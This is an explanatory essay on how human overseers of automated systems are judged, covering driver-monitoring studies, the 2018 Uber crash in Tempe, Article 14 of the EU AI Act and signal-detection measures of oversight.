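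Even with standards set in advance, somebody has to choose which departure from them to call the failure. The NTSB chose the captain's monitoring. *A 1985 B747 Incident*, a short account of the same flight, instead says the main misjudgement was flying so high that the aircraft couldn't stay level on three engines without slowing towards a stall. The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, 4,000 feet above the three-engine cruising altitude given by the NTSB, but the NTSB doesn't list the altitude as a cause.

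Whether a crew's process gets examined also depends on the outcome. The same engine on the same aircraft had lost thrust at high altitude on two other flights that week, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. The NTSB cites those flights as proof that a crew had enough time to deal with the problem. It doesn't say whether either captain trimmed the rudder or disengaged the autopilot. If they did neither, they departed from the manual as this captain did, but the only record was a logbook entry about the engine.

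## How an overseer of automation is judged

An overseer is someone who monitors an automated system and has to step in when it fails. People who ask whether she did her job may want to know any of four things:

- what she knew about the system and its surroundings
- how well she monitored them
- how things turned out
- whether designers and managers gave her the means to know, and enough time to act

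Knowledge is the state and monitoring is the process, the two sides of the table that separated Ruth from Colin. Outcome and means need more attention with an overseer than with a pilot flying by hand. An overseer may have nothing to do for months, so things usually turn out well whatever she does, and she often sees the system only through displays that someone else chose.

### Why a clean record proves little

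An overseer has an accident only if the automation fails and she misses the failure. If the automation fails in a fraction $f$ of shifts, and she misses a fraction $m$ of the failures, then:

$$\text{chance of an accident per shift} = f \times m$$

The more reliable the automation, the less a manager can learn about its overseer from an absence of accidents. Suppose the automation fails once in 1,000 shifts, and a careful overseer misses 5 per cent of failures while a careless one misses 80 per cent. Over a year of 200 shifts, the careful overseer has about a 1 per cent chance of an accident and the careless one about 15 per cent. A manager who initially thought an overseer equally likely to be careful or careless should still put the chance of carelessness at 46 per cent after a year without an accident. If the automation failed only once in 10,000 shifts, the figure would be 49.6 per cent.

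An accident is much stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. If only one overseer in 20 is careless, the careful ones can have more than half the accidents because there are so many more of them.

Outcomes still matter because an overseer's purpose is to prevent harm, and a way of monitoring that prevents none could meet a standard that ignored outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This works well for an arrangement that thousands of people use, because a company can compare accident rates with and without it, but it works badly for judging one person on one night.

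### Knowing the facts but not what they mean

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects what an overseer knows. They compared five levels of automation in a navigation task that people worked on with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. At the lowest level, people made every decision themselves. At the middle levels, the program gave advice or made choices that people could approve or veto. At the highest level, it made every decision while people watched. Then the program failed and people had to take over.

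People who had worked under full automation were slower to decide after the failure, and probe questions showed they had been less aware of the situation. They knew the basic facts (Level 1) about as well as people who had made their own decisions, but they understood less well what the facts meant (Level 2).

Endsley and Kiris measured a state but explained the result by a process. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must work out what each fact implies for the journey, whereas someone watching a program choose can read the same facts without doing this. The pattern of scores fits that explanation better than simple inattention, which should have damaged knowledge of the basic facts as well. But the experiment did not directly measure how actively people were thinking. Those who had let the program choose also had less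 recent practice at choosing, which could explain some of the delay, though it would explain the probe scores less easily.

Later results are mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber used a finer scale of automation in a dynamic control task. People recovered from failures worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected among the options, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people understand a situation because they have to make the choices. In *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (2021), Linkov and Vanžura describe a similar conflict among driving studies, some of which found that awareness falls as automation increases, while others found that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set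 distance from the car in front, improves it in normal driving. One proposed explanation is that automation reduces awareness only when it takes over something that needed the driver's attention, so automating a skill that the driver uses without thinking would do little harm.

The people under full automation did worse when judged by what they knew. It would be odd to blame them, because the experimenters had decided how much of the work to leave to them. A manager who checked only whether they had read the relevant information might have found nothing wrong.

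### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem*, people knew the facts but lacked understanding. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found something similar with more at stake, in three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers and highly reliable but imperfect automation. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed two of these experiments, which involved 76 of the drivers, in detail.

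A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Each participant supervised it for 30 minutes while following another car at up to 70 km/h. Participants were told that the system had limitations, including objects in the lane, and that they must intervene when necessary. Those who looked away too often or for too long were reminded to watch the road.

The test took about 11 seconds. Coming over a crest, the driver could see a stationary object in the lane ahead, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car. The car in front then hid it from view. When that car suddenly changed lanes, the object was about 60 metres, or some three seconds, away. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

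Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. None of the 21 braked, and only about half had begun to steer by the time of the collision.

The experiment required only 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to take their hands off (26 per cent). About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. The figures give no sign that the requirement helped, although the groups were too small to rule out a reduction of about 15 percentage points.

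What the drivers expected mattered more. Nearly all of those who crashed (95 per cent) said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, even though the instructions had told them otherwise. Their ratings of how far they had trusted it to handle the object were also very different from those of the other drivers:

| Trust in the automation | Hit the object | Avoided it |
|---|---|---|
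| High | 21 | 25 |
| Medium | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 26 |

The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been trying to explain to themselves what had just happened. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat trust as associated with crashing, not as a proven cause. High trust also can't fully explain the crashes, since more than half of the drivers who reported it steered out of the way.

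In Endsley's terms, the drivers who crashed had Level 1 awareness of the object but wrongly projected what their own car would do. An overseer has to understand both the road and the automation, and can watch the road closely and still be wrong about what the car will do.

However, their monitoring was acceptable only over the last few seconds. Just before the object came into view, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road ahead about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the others. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the preceding half hour. A record of the whole drive would therefore have shown some warning signs for many of these drivers. Perhaps they looked away because they trusted the car, in which case looking away was a symptom of the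 false expectation.

The experiment also shows a weakness in asking people what they know. Sixty of the 76 drivers had received detailed classroom training on the system's limitations. If an experimenter had asked them beforehand whether the car would always avoid an object in its lane, many would presumably have correctly said no, yet some of them waited for it to do so. After half an hour of faultless driving by the car, what they were ready to act on may have differed from what they could report, and a probe would detect only the latter.

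Pipkorn and colleagues' study reanalyses the same drivers, so it isn't a replication. The nearest thing to a follow-up is in Pipkorn (2022), *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*. An automated system with full responsibility for driving issued a request to take over before drivers met the same event, and nobody crashed. The warning wasn't the only difference, because these drivers also didn't have to supervise the car before the request. Some of them looked at the road less than the supervising drivers were supposed to, and in Pipkorn's experiments drivers' attention to the road stayed below the level of ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after a request. They still did better, apparently because they knew they were now responsible for driving.

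Victor and colleagues, who all worked for Volvo Cars, concluded that the remedy was to design cars that either do not rely on the driver or leave no doubt that they need an active driver.

### What a car can check about its driver

Systems like those Victor and colleagues simulated are already common, and the industry calls them Level 2 automation. As *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains, the car steers and controls its speed, but it doesn't have to warn the driver of a problem, because the driver is supposed to notice. Regulators therefore want the car to check that the driver is paying attention.

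European rules used to focus on whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. The 2017 version that Pipkorn and colleagues describe required a car to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after 30. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, also requires systems that both steer and control speed to monitor where the driver is looking. Separate EU rules now require new cars to have a distraction warning, whether or not they have automation. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come on after the driver has looked down, for example at a phone, for about 3.5 seconds.

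A car can enforce such rules with sensors for touch or force on the steering wheel and a camera pointed at the driver's face. These can detect an empty seat, closed eyes or a long look at a phone, but not whether a driver is thinking about something else or expects the car to brake by itself. All but one of the 76 drivers on the Swedish track had their eyes on the road in the last two seconds, so at least 20 of the 21 who crashed would have passed a camera check at that point.

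Drivers can also easily pass steering-wheel checks without paying attention. The required nudge, a small tug on the wheel that shows someone is there, has nothing to do with the traffic and can become a habit. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver who sometimes "forgot to do the nudging" while listening to music or making a phone call, after which the car beeped and prompted the driver to take over. Another driver found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off.

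Cameras are harder to fool, but a driver can learn how long the system lets her look away and glance up just in time. Even a driver who is watching the road may not be ready to take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further along the road more often than manual drivers, but were less stable when they had to take over and steer around an obstacle. One suggested reason is that they were no longer using their eyes to guide their steering.

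A monitoring standard still has practical advantages. A car can check the driver's gaze throughout a journey and respond before anything goes wrong. Drivers can know the rule in advance and can usually control whether they comply.

Nobody can check knowledge in the same way. Linkov and Vanžura consider eye tracking suitable for public roads, but probes that interrupt the task clearly unsuitable. A question asked while the car is moving would also prompt the driver to look for the answer, as SPAM's probes can.

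Fixed questions can miss things too. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who is constantly aware of the weather but gets no credit for it because nobody asks. The researchers instead had ten people watch eight videos of driving and describe aloud what was happening and what would happen next. This produced a richer record, but someone has to decide what a good description would have contained, and the video has to stop before the viewer describes it.

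Tests of knowledge are therefore more practical for training and licensing than for a journey in progress. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a car that simulated a more advanced kind of automation, which drives until it asks the person to take over. The researchers concluded from what the assessors said while supervising it that continuous awareness of the situation was a prerequisite for both trust and action. Experienced examiners may well recognise a driver who lacks this awareness, but the study didn't test whether they would agree with each other about which drivers lack it.

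### The death at Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car being developed by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, it later emerged that the operator had been watching television on her phone. Her lawyers disputed this and said the programme was only playing in the background while she checked work messages.

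According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and failed to predict her path. The software's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Once it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, a feature that Uber had added to prevent false alarms. The operator looked up about a second before the impact.

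The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. The operator could have learned what was happening by looking through the windscreen, unlike Ruth, whose displays were wrong.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing the risks of its tests inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to deal with their complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off while the test system was driving. Managers had video of the operators and could have checked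 whether they were using their phones, but rarely looked at it. Until the crash, Uber was in effect using outcomes to judge whether its operators were paying attention.

The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

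These findings can all be right. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, so it had reason to list everything that someone could change. A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence, and an employer's failings don't necessarily excuse an employee who takes her eyes off the road. The objection to using only the monitoring standard at Tempe is practical. If Uber had dismissed this operator and changed nothing else, her replacement would have sat alone for hours in the same kind of car, with nobody checking the recordings.

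Judging the means is also vulnerable to hindsight, because after any accident an investigator can think of a better display or a stricter supervisor. The hindsight objection therefore applies to designers and managers as well as operators. It is weaker here because bored overseers had been a familiar problem in aviation for decades, so it was foreseeable in 2018 that someone alone in a self-driving car might pick up a phone.

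A fair judgement also has to consider what the overseer was able to do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* argues that a driver's ability should count when people assign culpability, because supervising automation for a long time makes it much harder to take over quickly. It notes that drivers lose awareness when they choose to do something else, such as using the entertainment system, but also when their minds wander during a monotonous drive. It is much harder for a driver to avoid boredom than to leave a phone alone.

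UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses models of a "competent and careful" human driver to establish which collisions an automated system should be able to prevent. Investigators could judge overseers more precisely against a similar reference, but it would have to be realistic. They should compare someone who has spent an uneventful hour watching a car steer itself with a competent and careful person who has done the same, rather than with someone who has been steering.

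### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have begun to write standards for overseers of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. It uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. In paraphrase, its parts are:

| Part | What it requires | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
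| 14(1) | Providers design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Design |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Outcome, as an aim |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context; providers build them in or specify them for the deployer | Design and organisation |
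| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, and can monitor it and detect anomalies | Understanding and monitoring |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Understanding, of themselves |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act |
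| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system safely | Power to act, and design |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | Checking |

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables overseers to understand and monitor it. It doesn't require an overseer to know anything at a given moment, so a provider could comply even if the overseer had fallen asleep. Article 14 therefore mostly sets a standard for the means of oversight. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

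Not all the kinds of understanding in 14(4) are situation awareness in Endsley's sense. Noticing that the system is behaving strangely now is situation awareness, but knowing what it can and can't do is a mental model. The awareness of over-reliance in 14(4)(b) is knowledge about oneself, which her definition also excludes. It may still be the most useful item on the list, since the drivers on the Swedish track would have benefited from it.

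These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 won't apply to them directly.

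It will be hard to tell whether anyone is complying. A provider can show an inspector a manual, a dashboard and a stop button, but that doesn't establish that a tired employee with 300 cases to get through can understand the system. Gaube and colleagues note that the criteria for compliance are difficult to turn into tests. Even the requirement for two people in 14(5) could backfire. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, presumably because each could leave it to the other. Requiring separate checks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since someone who knows that a colleague will also check may check less carefully.

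### Oversight as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and decides whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. In their account, she can succeed only if the cues are available, she is able to notice them, and she interprets them correctly.

These preconditions distinguish the cases well. Ruth had no cue to the true level of her tank, and the remedy is a better display. At Tempe, the cue was in front of the car but the operator was looking elsewhere, and the remedy is closer supervision. The drivers who hit the bag or the inflatable car noticed it but misjudged what it required of them, and the remedy is a clearer division of responsibility. Each remedy would do little in the other two cases.

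Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that a workable intervention must exist. They also list situation awareness, a term they use much as Endsley does, to mean a correct understanding of the situation, informed by monitoring.

Signal detection theory also separates how well an overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones from how readily she objects. The usual measure of the ability is

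$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that she questions, $F$ is the share of correct outputs that she questions, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, two radiologists might review the results of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

| | Wrong outputs questioned | Correct outputs questioned | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
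| Radiologist A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Radiologist B | 60% | 8% | 1.66 |

A and B are almost equally good at recognising a wrong output, but B wants stronger evidence before objecting. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, A catches eight and needlessly questions 198 correct ones, while B catches six and needlessly questions 79. Counting only missed bleeds would make B seem the worse overseer, but if her hospital rewards speed, her misses reflect its priorities as much as her own. Gaube and colleagues name targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs as a threat to oversight.

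The calculation requires someone to know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody may find out for months. An employer can get round this by planting errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. With 20 planted errors, the careful overseer from the earlier example would miss about one and the careless one about 16, so a manager could tell them apart within weeks instead of waiting years for an accident. An overseer can't pass this test just by nudging a wheel or staring at a screen, and she doesn't have to stop work to answer questions.

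This method also has limits. Overseers may learn to recognize planted errors, and whoever plants them can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of. Some failures of AI systems, such as a gradual decline in accuracy or a bias against one group of applicants, appear only across many cases. People reviewing single cases could not be expected to see these, so Gaube and colleagues want other people to monitor the system over longer periods. Planting errors is also unacceptable where the error itself could hurt someone. The bag of rubbish on the Swedish track was in effect a planted error, and it needed a closed road and a safety driver.

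Where errors can be planted, they also help to separate the overseer's performance from her working conditions. If one radiologist in 20 misses most of the planted errors, she probably needs help or a different job. If 18 in 20 do, the cause is more likely to be the display, the workload or the task itself. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats when they are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it, and a hospital that disciplined all 18 would be making scapegoats of them.
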